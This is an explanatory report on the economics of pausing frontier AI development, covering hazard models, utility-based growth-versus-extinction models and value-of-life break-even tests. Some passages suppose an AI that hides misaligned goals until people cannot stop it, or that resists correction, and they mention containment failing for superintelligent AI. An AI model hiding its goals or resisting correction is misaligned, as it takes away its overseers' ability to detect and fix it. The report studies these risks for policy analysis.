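Gan combines these parts in one equation for the monthly hazard:

λ = (h + k × v) × e⁻ˢ

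Here h is the state risk from having the current model in use, k is the step risk from each unit of new capability, v is the speed at which capability rises, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. The hazard halves when S grows by 0.69. State risk and step risk contribute equally at full speed. Gan places three-quarters of the total danger in the last three months.

Adding up the hazard over the whole period gives the cumulative hazard, H. The probability of catastrophe is then

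P = 1 − e⁻ᴴ

A 75% probability corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386, so H isn't a percentage and can be greater than 1.

Suppose the lab stops capability research for one month at the start of the takeoff period and keeps safety research at 5% of compute. Safety knowledge grows by 0.086, which removes about 0.119 from future hazard. Using the existing model for an extra month adds about 0.002. The net reduction of 0.117 lowers H from 1.386 to 1.269 and the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 72%. The first month therefore removes about 3 percentage points of risk, and reading 0.117 as 11.7 points would overstate this almost fourfold.

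### What labs do during the year

The same formula gives the value of a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period. Gan calculates the last row of the table, and the first two rows apply the formula to other cases.

| What happens during the 12 months | Chance of catastrophe afterwards |
|---|---|
| Nobody learns anything about safety | 76% |
| Labs use all their compute for customers | 57% |
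| Safety research keeps its usual 5% of compute | 40% |
| Safety research also gets the compute that capability research was using | 15% |

The second row shows the AI Futures Project's simplest pause. Labs still learn something, because Gan assumes that half of their usual learning needs no dedicated compute. For example, they can watch how customers use existing models. But the pause removes only 18 points of risk, compared with 60 if the spare chips go to safety research. Giving those chips to customers would limit the economic cost of a pause the most, but it is also one of the least protective options.

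All four rows assume that after the pause, the lab develops its models at the original pace, exactly a year late. By then it has four times as much compute, so keeping to that pace means giving capability research only an eighth of the total instead of half. Regulators would therefore have to keep restricting research after the pause ended.

### Taking compute from customers

Under one of Gan's policies, the lab spends the first year entirely on safety research. It then develops new models at the original pace with an eighth of its compute and uses the rest for safety. This leaves a 2% chance of catastrophe if safety research is as productive as in Gan's main scenario, and an 8% chance if it is only 69% as productive. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years.

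Under this policy, customers get no service for 30 months. The five-year loss is only 13% because Gan assumes that compute keeps doubling every six months, which makes it about a thousand times larger after five years. Nearly all the value therefore comes near the end, when customers have their service back. Gan measures services with an index of how much compute customers get and how good the models are, so the 13% isn't a share of GDP.

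This is nearly the opposite of Bayesian Investor's pause, in which existing models stay on sale and more chips become available to run them. A hospital or software company that had reorganised around AI would have to do without it for two and a half years. By comparison, the withdrawal of Fable and Mythos lasted 18 days, and customers could switch to other models.

If safety research is as productive as in Gan's main scenario, a milder version also reduces the risk to 8%. The lab spends seven and a half months learning, then gives 21% of its compute to capability research, 40% to safety research and 39% to serving customers. Customers lose 4% of the services they would otherwise receive over five years, but they still lose about half of those in the first two years.

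Labs could also lower the risk without any delay. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan models a policy that keeps capability research at full speed and takes the extra safety compute from customers, mostly early in the takeoff period. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% with a lower starting risk. Customers give up 11.5% of the services they would have received during the takeoff period, which is less than 0.4% of what they would have received over five years. In a simpler version with constant shares, the same budget raises safety research from 5% of compute to about 15%.

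That 24-point cut is about two-thirds of what the AI Futures Project hopes to get from regulation and a year's lead. Comparing a pause with labs' present safety spending may therefore credit the pause with a gain that labs could have made without it. Customers needn't pay for that gain, either. Gan finds that taking the compute from capability research would cost them less, if labs in general use as little of their compute for paying customers as Anthropic's accounts suggest.

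### When two countries are developing AI

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a second country that starts six months behind and learns about safety half as fast. If both race, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80%. A 12-month pause by the leader alone lowers it to 29%, and a 12-month pause by both lowers it only slightly further, to 27%.

An agreement allows a longer pause than the leader could manage alone, since the leader would lose its lead after pausing for 12 months. A joint pause of 24 months leaves a 7% chance of catastrophe, one of 36 months leaves 2.3%, and a fourth year lowers it only to 1.5%.

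Gan gets these low figures by assuming that when the first country completes its takeoff period, its AI ends the danger in both countries, perhaps by defending the world against the other country's systems. If each country's AI instead remains dangerous until that country finishes its own takeoff period, a 24-month joint pause leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe. Almost all the benefit of the longer pause therefore depends on this assumption, and the first country might not be able or willing to protect everyone.

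Some American rules could raise the global risk if China kept racing. When Gan leaves China out of the scenario, a monthly risk ceiling lowers the chance that American AI causes a catastrophe from 75% to 65%. With China racing, the same ceiling raises the global chance from 80% to 97%, and a rule that makes labs use older models for research raises it to 87%. Both rules slow American labs most near the end of the scenario, when the models are most dangerous and China can catch up. Rules that fix how labs divide their compute spread the delay more evenly, and one that allots 5% to capability research and 25% to safety lowers the global chance to 41%.

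To allow for this problem, the AI Futures Project would loosen the ceiling if China sped up, whereas Gan tests a fixed ceiling.

### When a pause adds risk

A pause adds risk if safety research makes no progress, because the existing models stay in use. At the start of the takeoff period, a year's pause adds less than one percentage point to the chance of catastrophe, since those models are still fairly safe. Slowing down later adds more risk. Gan finds that, without safety progress, the minimum compute shares would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5 points and a 21-month lag on research models would raise it by 17.

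A pause can also come too late. If safety research keeps its usual share, waiting another month to pause lowers the risk only until about month 16 of the 18. By then the current model is so dangerous that keeping it in use does more harm than the new knowledge can prevent.

The AI Futures Project wants most of the delay to come late, because smarter AIs would be better at alignment research. Gan tests this idea by assuming that safety research becomes three times as productive during the takeoff period and that half of early knowledge becomes useless for later models. The best time to start a 12-month pause then moves to month nine, but this lowers the chance of catastrophe only slightly, to 27% from 30% for a pause that starts immediately. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has also argued that a later pause can be worth more.

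*AI 2040* pauses even later, at exactly the level where Gan's takeoff period ends. If labs got there at full speed, just keeping such a model in use would carry about a 45% chance of catastrophe per month in Gan's scenario. But under the plan, labs would get there more slowly and would know more about safety. The plan also relies on keeping the AIs locked inside guarded data centres, which Astral Codex Ten expects to work for AIs at the level of top human experts but not for superintelligence. If this containment doesn't work at the level where the plan pauses, that level is one of the worst possible places to stop.

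Another problem is that unused compute would pile up during a pause, which researchers call a compute overhang. Kokotajlo warns that if an agreement broke down, countries might resume the race with ten or even a hundred times as much compute as before. By Gan's equations, if labs went back to using half their compute for capability research, an 18-month takeoff would take about 11 months after a one-year pause and only one month after a five-year pause. Real compute would probably grow more slowly than in these calculations, because labs would order fewer chips during a pause.

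Gan finds that, because of the overhang, even a year of pause in which nobody learns anything can lower the chance of catastrophe by almost 5 percentage points if it comes at the start. With more compute, labs later pass through the most dangerous levels faster and spend less time exposed to state risk. But this works only if moving twice as fast creates no more than twice the monthly step risk. Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner have pointed out that if hurrying makes labs careless, the overhang could add risk instead.

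*AI 2040* proposes dealing with the overhang by making new compute easy to destroy. The US and China could each hold a kill switch for the other's new data centres, or the US could build its new data centres in Mongolia and China could build its in Canada, where a rival could destroy them without starting a world war. If the deal collapsed, both countries would be back to roughly the compute they had before it. That would be safer than an overhang, but it would mean building trillions of dollars' worth of equipment that governments had promised to destroy in a crisis.

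Finally, a country might cheat. In Gan's two-country model, a follower that secretly resumed development at the start of a joint pause would need 12 months to overtake the leader. After two years of pause, it would need less than six months, because it would have more chips. As the pause went on, inspectors would therefore have less time to catch it and would have to look harder. In Gan's main example, inspections become too expensive for both countries to accept after about 19 months. Halving their cost extends this to almost 32 months, still short of the five-year pause planned in *AI 2040*, and doubling it means the agreement never starts.

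These dates are only illustrations, because Gan chose how much the two governments value winning, surviving and inspecting. Gan also assumes the cheating country can use its whole normal research programme. That programme would be much slower with only the 1.5% of compute that *AI 2040*'s planners think a government could hide.

### A circular estimate

Gan's results can't confirm the AI Futures Project's estimates, because Gan took the most important numbers from them. Gan assumed that a 12-month pause lowers the chance of catastrophe by 35 points, from 75% to 40%, and then calculated that safety research would have to produce learning at the 8.3% monthly rate to achieve this.

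Gan also supplied the link to a 12-month pause. The AI Futures Project guessed that a whole system of risk assessments could reach 40%, and some of that improvement would come from safer designs and better security inside the labs. If so, the delay itself does less than Gan assumes.

The model is still useful for comparing policies. For example, it shows why labs' use of their spare chips matters so much and why a pause near the end can backfire. Gan acknowledges the model's limits and describes the numbers as judgements rather than estimates. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses the same 18-month takeoff period to study competing labs, so it isn't an independent check either.

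The table shows how the benefit of a year's pause changes with the two numbers that matter most. The figures come from Gan's formula and assume that the pause comes at the start of the takeoff period and that safety research gets its usual share of compute.

| Chance of catastrophe without a pause | Points removed if safety research is as productive as Gan assumes | If it is half as productive | If it is a quarter as productive |
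|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 35 | 18 | 8 |
| 25% | 15 | 9 | 5 |
| 10% | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 5% | 3 | 2 | 1 |

### Forecasters who see less danger

Many people's estimates of the risk would put them in the lower rows of the table. Gan cites Samotsvety, a forecasting group that in 2022 put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, and surveys in which the median AI researcher put the chance of a catastrophe at 5% to 10%.

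*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts gave each more than a 5% chance of causing catastrophic harm, even if governments and companies took practical precautions. But the list includes cyberattacks, unemployment and environmental damage, so these answers aren't estimates of the chance of an AI takeover. A pause on frontier training might also do little to prevent some of these harms, because people could cause them with existing models.

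The forecasters and the AI Futures Project may disagree less than it seems. A forecast for 2100 includes the chance that AI never becomes powerful enough to take over, while the 75% estimate assumes a full-speed takeoff. Someone who gave such a takeoff a one-in-three chance and accepted the 75% estimate would also report a 25% chance of takeover.

The estimates also cover different periods. Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)* converts forecasts for 2100 into a yearly risk, and by its formula a 25% chance over 75 years is about 0.4% a year. That average is a poor guide to the value of a pause, because most of the danger would probably come in the few years when AI was advancing fastest. A one-year pause just before those years could lower the total risk by many percentage points, but one decades earlier might barely lower it.

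### Researchers who think a year is too short

Some people who are most worried about AI doubt that one year would help much. Kokotajlo expects alignment to take more than a year and isn't sure that a decade would be enough. An AI that had learned the wrong goals might hide them until people could no longer stop it, so researchers can't simply test for the problem and fix it. They would probably also have to halt several times and retrain models differently.

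Kokotajlo is more hopeful about a pause that lasts long enough to produce trustworthy AI researchers. A billion of them, thinking a hundred times as fast as people, might solve the problem in a few years. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is more optimistic about shorter delays. Gan reports that he argues slowing down could allow a year or two for safety work, and that today's models already make this work far more productive than it was a few years ago.

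The disagreement is partly about whether an incomplete solution gives any protection. In Gan's model it does, because every month of research makes all later AI systems a little safer. But suppose nothing works until researchers have solved the whole problem, and solving it is equally likely to take any length of time up to 20 years. A one-year pause then has a 5% chance of being long enough, so it lowers a 75% risk only to about 71%. A ten-year pause lowers it to about 38%.

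Scher and colleagues want AI development halted until it can go ahead without catastrophic risk, even if that takes decades. If they are right about how hard alignment is, a one-year pause would be useful mainly as a first step towards a much longer one.

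## Charles Jones's model of growth against extinction and the reply to it

Extra growth and the risk of extinction have no common unit, so a government can't directly subtract one from the other. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones converts both into utility, economists' measure of how good people's lives are. He imagines a society that can switch on an AI that makes the economy grow unusually fast but, in each year it runs, has a small chance of killing everyone. The society has to choose how long to run it.

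### How fast extra income loses value

Economists use a number called γ (gamma) to describe how quickly extra income loses value as people get richer. Jones uses a standard formula:

u(c) = ū + c¹⁻ᵞ / (1 − γ)

Here u is the utility of a year of life and c is consumption per person, with today's US average set to 1. Being dead has a utility of zero, and the constant ū determines how much better it is to be alive. When γ is 1, the formula becomes u(c) = ū + ln c, which is called logarithmic utility.

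With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, without limit. When γ is 2, each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, so utility approaches a ceiling. Jones sets ū so that a year of life in the US is worth about six years of consumption ($250,000 compared with $40,000). With γ at 2, this puts utility at 6 today and the ceiling at 7. Even infinite wealth would then make life only a sixth better, which is little to gain for risking everyone's life. Most estimates of γ from people's actual behaviour are above 1.

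### When to switch off the AI

Suppose the AI raises consumption by a rate g each year and carries a yearly extinction risk of δ. To keep the mathematics simple, Jones lets all the growth and risk from T years of AI arrive at once, after which consumption stays constant forever. Society chooses T to maximise expected utility:

EU = e^(−δT) × (N/ρ) × u(c₀ × e^(gT))

The first factor is the chance of surviving. The second converts one person's utility in one year into a total for everyone over all future years, where N is the population and ρ is the discount rate. The third is the utility of people's higher consumption if they survive.

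Running the AI for one more year raises each person's utility by g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the utility of one extra unit of consumption. It also brings a chance δ of losing all utility, at an expected cost of δ × u(c). Society should stop when the gain no longer exceeds the cost:

u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g/δ

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It starts at 6 and rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money. The population and the discount rate cancel because they affect the gain and the loss equally.

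Jones tries growth of 10% a year with an extinction risk of 1% a year, and calls the risk figures "completely made up". In his model, these figures imply that society should run the AI until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

| γ | Years of running the AI | Rise in consumption | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
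| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

With logarithmic utility, the value of a year of life is 6 + ln c, which reaches 10 only when people are 55 times as rich. With γ at 2, the value is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when people are 57% richer.

If the AI's risk is 2% a year, society should never switch it on, for any of these values of γ. The stopping point falls to 5, and a year of life is already worth more than that, at 6. With logarithmic utility, raising the risk from 1% to 2% therefore reduces the time society should run the AI from 40 years to zero.

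Poorer people would accept more risk. With γ at 2, a year of life is worth only 2.5 years of consumption to someone who consumes half the US average, so that person would want to switch on even the AI with a 2% risk. Rich and poor countries could therefore disagree about a limit even if they agreed about the danger.

### Infinite consumption and longer lives

In Jones's second model, society takes a one-time risk of extinction when it first uses the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year forever and 1% of people die each year. The table gives the highest risk society should accept.

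| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

With γ at 2, infinite consumption justifies barely more risk than 10% growth does. It raises utility to the ceiling of 7 immediately, but ordinary growth would eventually raise it most of the way there. If γ is 1 or less, infinite consumption is worth any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds that result unappealing and considers it a reason to prefer higher values of γ.

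Halving the death rate makes a much bigger difference. Extra income loses value as people get richer, but extra years of life don't, so society is weighing lives saved against lives put at risk. In the model, a 1% death rate and 1% of other discounting make each future year count 2% less than the one before. One unit of utility a year, continued forever, is then worth 50 units today. If AI cuts the death rate to 0.5%, the same stream is worth about 67 units. A planner would accept up to about a 25% risk of extinction for that improvement alone, because a 75% chance of 67 units is worth about 50.

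Giving the future more weight can raise or lower the acceptable extinction risk. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, it lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't reduce deaths. If AI halves the death rate, the added weight raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because many more generations get the longer lives.

The medical case depends on AI doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, which is close to what Amodei predicted and far beyond anything AI-designed drugs have achieved. It also assumes that society can't get the longer lives without taking the risk. Jones adds that the model treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is worse and would accept less risk than the table suggests.

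### Ordinary growth and the option to wait

In Jones's first model, all growth ends when society switches off the AI. If the economy instead keeps growing by 2% a year, the AI adds only eight percentage points, and extinction destroys a future that was going to improve anyway. Letting the risk arrive year by year as well gives a new stopping rule for logarithmic utility:

u(c) = (g − g₀)/δ − g₀/ρ

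Here g₀ is growth without AI. With the AI's growth at 10% and its risk at 1%, the planner runs the AI for 15 years instead of 40 at a discount rate of 4%, and not at all at 1%. The discount rate matters now because a patient planner cares more about the ordinary growth that extinction would prevent. With γ at 2, the planner never runs the AI if the discount rate is below 7%.

Jones also leaves out the option to wait while researchers make the AI safer, though he mentions that it may be best to delay until the risk can't fall any further. Suppose the AI would bring 30% growth at a 1% risk of extinction a year, and each year of safety research before its release cuts that risk by about a tenth. With γ at 2, a discount rate of 2% and ordinary growth of 2%, the best plan is to wait for about 15 years and then run the AI for about six. The total risk is then 1.4%, compared with 2.4% if society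 starts immediately and stops at the best time.

An early published calculation of this kind found that a pause was often not worthwhile, especially when extra income lost value quickly. Its code had stopped at a solution that was better than similar ones but not the best overall. A correction in August 2025 found that pauses were worthwhile in cases the original table had got wrong.

Jones's second model can also show how much safety research has to achieve in a year. Suppose using the AI today carries a one-time risk of 4%. The table shows how low the risk must be after a year to make waiting worthwhile, if the economy grows by 2% in the meantime.

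| What the AI brings | γ | Risk after a year must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 2 | 3.9% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 2 | 3.4% |
| 10% growth | 1 | 3.3% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 1 | 2.9% |

These requirements are modest. Even in the last row, a year of research has to remove only about a quarter of the risk to justify the pause, while in Gan's calibration it removes almost two-thirds. A pause does more harm when AI would save many lives, but it only delays that benefit, so it needs much less justification than a permanent ban. If researchers learned nothing during the year, however, waiting would lower welfare in all four cases.

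### A planner who may refuse

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how much risk a planner would accept from transformative AI, meaning AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. They distinguish four steps on the way to catastrophe. Transformative AI arrives with probability p₁ and takes over the main decisions with probability p₂. Its goals then conflict with human welfare from the start with probability p₃. If they don't, there is still a probability p₄ that the AI resists correction when its goals later turn out to be wrong. The total chance of catastrophe is

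p₁ × p₂ × [p₃ + (1 − p₃) × p₄]

If all four probabilities are one half, the total is about 19%. The fourth step is an important difference from Jones's model, in which AI is either fatal immediately or safe forever.

In their main case, γ is 1.5, the discount rate is 3%, and growth is 30% a year after an AI takeover, compared with 1.75% without one. The planner accepts an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28%. If extinction is certain to come eventually, the planner builds the AI only if people will survive at least 196 years. If the yearly risk keeps rising as consumption grows, the planner refuses to build it.

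With logarithmic utility, the acceptable immediate risk rises to 45%, but the planner would still give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction.

The 0.28% depends heavily on how much a year of life is assumed to be worth. Growiec and Prettner treat consumption near subsistence as no better than death and start the economy at about 47,000 times that level. With γ at 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, or about $17 million at US consumption levels, compared with six years of consumption in Jones's model. Using Jones's six years and keeping the rest of their main case the same raises the acceptable risk from 0.28% to about 16%. The planner would still be cautious but would no longer refuse almost every risky AI.

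### If standing still is also dangerous

In Jones's model, the planner can always refuse AI and go on living safely. Growiec and Prettner's main comparison includes the same option. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), Trammell and Aschenbrenner question whether this safe option exists. Nuclear weapons and engineered viruses are already possible, and humanity might need better technology to make them less dangerous.

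In a simple example with only state risk, technology passes through two dangerous levels before it reaches a safe one. The chance of extinction is 0.1% a year at the present level and 0.2% a year at the next, and each level normally lasts 50 years. The total risk is about 14%. If technology advances twice as fast, each level lasts 25 years and the total risk falls to about 7%.

The faster path carries a higher risk of extinction over the first 50 years, 7.2% compared with 4.9% on the slower path, because society reaches the more dangerous level sooner. But by then the faster society is safe, while the slower one still faces 50 years at the more dangerous level. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say in their January 2025 slides that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology. If society stops at the present level forever, it has a 63% chance of extinction within 1,000 years and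 is almost certain to die out eventually.

This argument works only if a safe level exists. If every later level is dangerous too, extinction is certain at any ordinary speed, and hurrying doesn't help.

Growiec and Prettner partly answer this by estimating how long humanity can expect to survive under different risks. With natural disasters alone, they put the expected lifespan at a few hundred thousand years or more. Nuclear and biological weapons might make it ten or a hundred times shorter, and unsafe transformative AI would probably cut it to decades. If they are right, staying with current technology is dangerous, but much less so than building unsafe AI.

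### When hurrying makes each step riskier

The example leaves out step risk, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call transition risk. In their model, the yearly step risk rises with the speed of progress raised to a power ζ (zeta). When ζ is 1, going twice as fast doubles the yearly risk but halves the number of years, so the total risk stays the same. They interpret Jones's first model as this case. When ζ is above 1, going faster raises the total step risk.

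The table adds step risk to the example, with ζ set to 2. Doubling the speed then quadruples the yearly step risk and doubles the total.

| Speed of progress | State risk only | With a step risk of 4% at normal speed | With a step risk of 45% at normal speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of normal | 45% | 46% | 53% |
| Half of normal | 26% | 27% | 45% |
| Normal | 14% | 17% | 53% |
| Twice normal | 7% | 14% | 72% |
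| Four times normal | 4% | 18% | 91% |

The safest of these speeds is twice normal when the step risk is small and half normal when it is large. Someone who shares the AI Futures Project's fears about a full-speed takeoff would choose the last column and want to slow down.

The latest version of the paper, from December 2025, makes a similar point. In a passage quoted in *Strategy* (2026), from the business newsletter 2PM, it explains that if step risk rises more than in proportion to speed, the safest growth rate may be finite, but it remains positive as long as there is any state risk. In the abstract, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) add that this rate "may easily be high". Below that rate, faster progress raises consumption and lowers total risk.

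If all the risk comes from taking steps, a complete and permanent stop is the safest course, even where going faster would be safer than going slowly.

### Rich enough to buy safety

Growth can also reduce risk by making people willing to give up more consumption for safety. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main model, technology sets the most that people could consume, and they can give up part of it to lower the risk, for example by paying for better detection of pandemics or banning a profitable but dangerous product. A poor society gives up nothing, so risk rises as its technology improves. As a society gets richer, it values extra years of life more relative to extra consumption, so it gives up a growing share of its consumption and the risk eventually falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern that economists have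 proposed for pollution.

The pattern depends on the same γ that makes Jones's planner cautious. With γ at 2, doubling consumption raises the value of a year of life from 6 years of consumption to 13 years at the new, higher level, so spending on safety becomes much more worthwhile. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, humanity has a chance of surviving forever only if γ is above 1. At lower values, people's desire for more consumption stays too strong for the risk to fall fast enough.

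Their simulation sets γ at 1.5 and today's extinction risk at about 0.1% a year. The risk begins to fall after roughly 25 years, and humanity has about a 65% chance of long-term survival. Jumping ahead ten years in technological progress would raise that chance by 0.7 percentage points. By the same arithmetic, stopping all technological progress for one year would lower it by less than 0.1 percentage points.

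When governments respond well, faster growth can reduce total risk even if ζ is somewhat above 1, because higher risk leads people to spend more on safety. But this result partly depends on safety measures that cover many experiments at once. Monitoring sewage for new viruses, for example, protects people however many laboratories are working, whereas every laboratory needs its own protective equipment.

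The assumption of good policy is harder to defend for AI. A company that keeps the profits from a better model but bears only a small part of the harm from a global catastrophe will spend too little on safety, however rich it gets. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad enough policy could reverse their result, and they don't present the result as an argument against regulating dangerous technologies.

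### Learning before an irreversible choice

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023) supports slower adoption for a different reason. As Jones summarises it, they show that delaying a technology with large benefits and large harms may be best for society if the harms are partly irreversible.

Learning can make such a delay worthwhile. Suppose a new technology is equally likely to be safe or harmful, and a year's research would reveal which. If it is safe, it is worth $20 trillion, of which $1 trillion comes in the first year. If it is harmful, it does $15 trillion of irreversible damage. Adopting it now is worth $2.5 trillion on average, so it passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. But waiting is worth $9.5 trillion on average, because society loses only the first year's benefit if the technology is safe and avoids the damage if it is harmful.

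If society could instead withdraw a harmful technology after a year, with only $0.5 trillion of damage, adopting it now would be worth $9.75 trillion and waiting would be a mistake. The case for delay therefore depends on both irreversible harm and a way to learn about it without taking the risk. Extinction is irreversible, but it is less clear whether researchers would learn enough during a pause, since some of AI's dangers may appear only in more capable models.

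### A pause is not a permanent stop

Most of these models compare building AI with never building it, or fast progress with slow progress in technology as a whole. A temporary pause on frontier AI differs from both because other technologies keep advancing and researchers can use the time to make AI safer.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main result applies only when all the relevant technologies speed up together, and they give an example in which it fails. If safety measures improve with time, regardless of how fast the dangerous technology advances, then speeding up that technology can turn a survivable future into certain extinction. An AI pause with well-funded safety research is closer to this example than to their main model, though less so if safety research depended on the frontier models that the pause prevented.

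Their point about state risk still counts somewhat against waiting. Suppose the world has a 0.1% chance of extinction each year from other causes, and safe AI would eliminate that risk. In the first row of the table on one-year pauses, researchers would have to lower the 4% risk by about 0.2 percentage points instead of 0.1. The effect of lost income on safety spending would be even smaller. With γ at 2, a pause that left people 1% poorer would lower the value of a year of life from 6 to about 5.9 years of consumption.

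State risk matters much more if a pause becomes a halt lasting decades, as it could under the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues. At 0.1% a year, a 50-year halt carries a state risk of about 5%. That is less than the 10% chance of extinction they consider unacceptable, but the halt reduces total risk only if it lowers the risk from AI by at least five percentage points.

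## The value of a statistical life and the discount rate in a pause decision

When government agencies assess a crash barrier or a pollution rule, they estimate how many deaths it would prevent, multiply that number by the value of a statistical life and compare the result with the cost. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) applies this method to AI. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). If the risk lies somewhere in the next 20 years, people could spread the payment over that period, at 5% to 6% of GDP a year.

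Jones uses Covid-19 to show that a society might pay this much. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP, partly by choice and partly under lockdown, in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of them. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large.

The comparison is loose. The 0.3% died despite the precautions, so that figure doesn't measure how many deaths the 4% prevented. Jones also accepts that the pandemic was short and that 4% wasn't necessarily the right amount. But the comparison is still useful because, as with a pause, most of the cost was economic activity that never happened.

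### Where the $10 million comes from

Economists often infer the value of a life from wages. Suppose lumberjacks earn an extra $1,000 a year for work that kills one in 1,000 of them. Together, 1,000 lumberjacks receive $1 million for one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $1 million. US agencies rely mainly on wage studies, while European agencies tend to ask people what they would pay, according to Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*

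The lumberjack example comes from a newspaper article quoted in *The myth of wage compensation for hazardous work rears its ugly head* (2026), a blog post that criticizes the article. The post follows the economist Peter Dorman in arguing there is no evidence that workers demand higher wages for dangerous jobs.

Official practice varies too. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now values a statistical life at $14.2 million, up from $9.1 million in 2012. In January 2026, by contrast, the Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting a dollar value on the deaths that its soot and ozone rules prevent, because it considers the estimates too uncertain, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026).

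### Jones's spending model

The $100,000 is what people would pay to remove the whole risk, but safety spending might remove only part of it. Jones's full model therefore chooses the yearly spending per person, x, that maximises

u(y − x) + [1 − δ(x)] × β × V

Here y is income, u is the utility of whatever people consume after paying for safety, δ(x) is the risk of extinction, V is the value of the rest of their lives if they survive, and β discounts the future. The risk falls as spending rises:

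δ(x) = δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × e⁻ᵅˣ]

In the main case, the risk without any spending (δ₀) is 1%, and it arrives once, after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk (φ), and α is set so that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, lowering the risk from 1% to 0.75%. A life is worth $10 million, γ is 2, and future generations have no weight.

| Case | Best spending, share of GDP per year | Risk that remains |
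|---|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| The risk arrives after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen inputs, including an initial risk between 0% and 2%. The optimal level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the runs and zero in a third of them, either because the risk was tiny or because money did little to reduce it. Jones told Gilson (2026) in an interview for Stanford's business school that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

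However, the main case fails the simple test that opens the paper. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. In return, the risk of death falls by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth $33,000 at $10 million per life. The mismatch seems to arise because the calculation values a person's remaining life at about 120 years of consumption but counts only one of the ten years of spending.

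With all ten years counted, the best spending in the main case is zero, and most of the simulated cases would probably fall to zero too. Spending becomes worthwhile once the initial risk passes roughly 2.4%. At an initial risk of 5%, one of the median answers in the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the best spending in the corrected model is about 8% of GDP a year.

This doesn't make safety research a bad buy, because Jones assumes that it lowers the risk very little for the money. In the main case, the first $300 billion lowers the risk by only 0.0035 percentage points. Nobody has measured the effect of such spending, and Shulman and Thornley assume a larger one: $400 billion spent on AI safety, pandemic defences and nuclear security would lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, about 20 times as much per dollar.

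### The break-even point for a pause

The same test works for a pause. It is worth its cost if

risk removed × value of a statistical life > cost per person

Suppose income is $90,000 per person and a pause costs 5% of one year's income, or $4,500. At $10 million per life, the pause breaks even if it lowers everyone's risk of death by 0.045 percentage points. A pause that costs a full year's income has to lower the risk by 0.9 points to break even.

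The table also includes two of the earlier growth estimates, in which AI raises annual growth by either one or eight percentage points for ten years and the delayed economy then catches up.

| Cost of a one-year pause | Cost per American | Break-even at $5 million per life | At $10 million | At $14.2 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of a year's income | $4,500 | 0.09 points | 0.045 points | 0.03 points |
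| AI adds 1 point to growth | $10,000 | 0.2 points | 0.1 points | 0.07 points |
| A full year's income | $90,000 | 1.8 points | 0.9 points | 0.6 points |
| AI adds 8 points to growth | $112,000 | 2.2 points | 1.1 points | 0.8 points |

The dispute over wage studies changes these thresholds by a factor of about three, and the dispute over growth changes them by a factor of eleven. Estimates of how much risk a year's pause would remove vary even more, from 35 percentage points down to one in the earlier table, and to zero if researchers learn nothing. Even a one-point reduction in risk is worth ten times what the pause costs if AI adds one percentage point to growth, but it is worth slightly less than the pause costs if AI adds eight.

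A government can also apply the test to each extra year of a pause. In Gan's two-country model, a fourth year of joint pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 2.3% to 1.5%. That 0.8-point reduction easily justifies a cost of $10,000 per person, but not $112,000.

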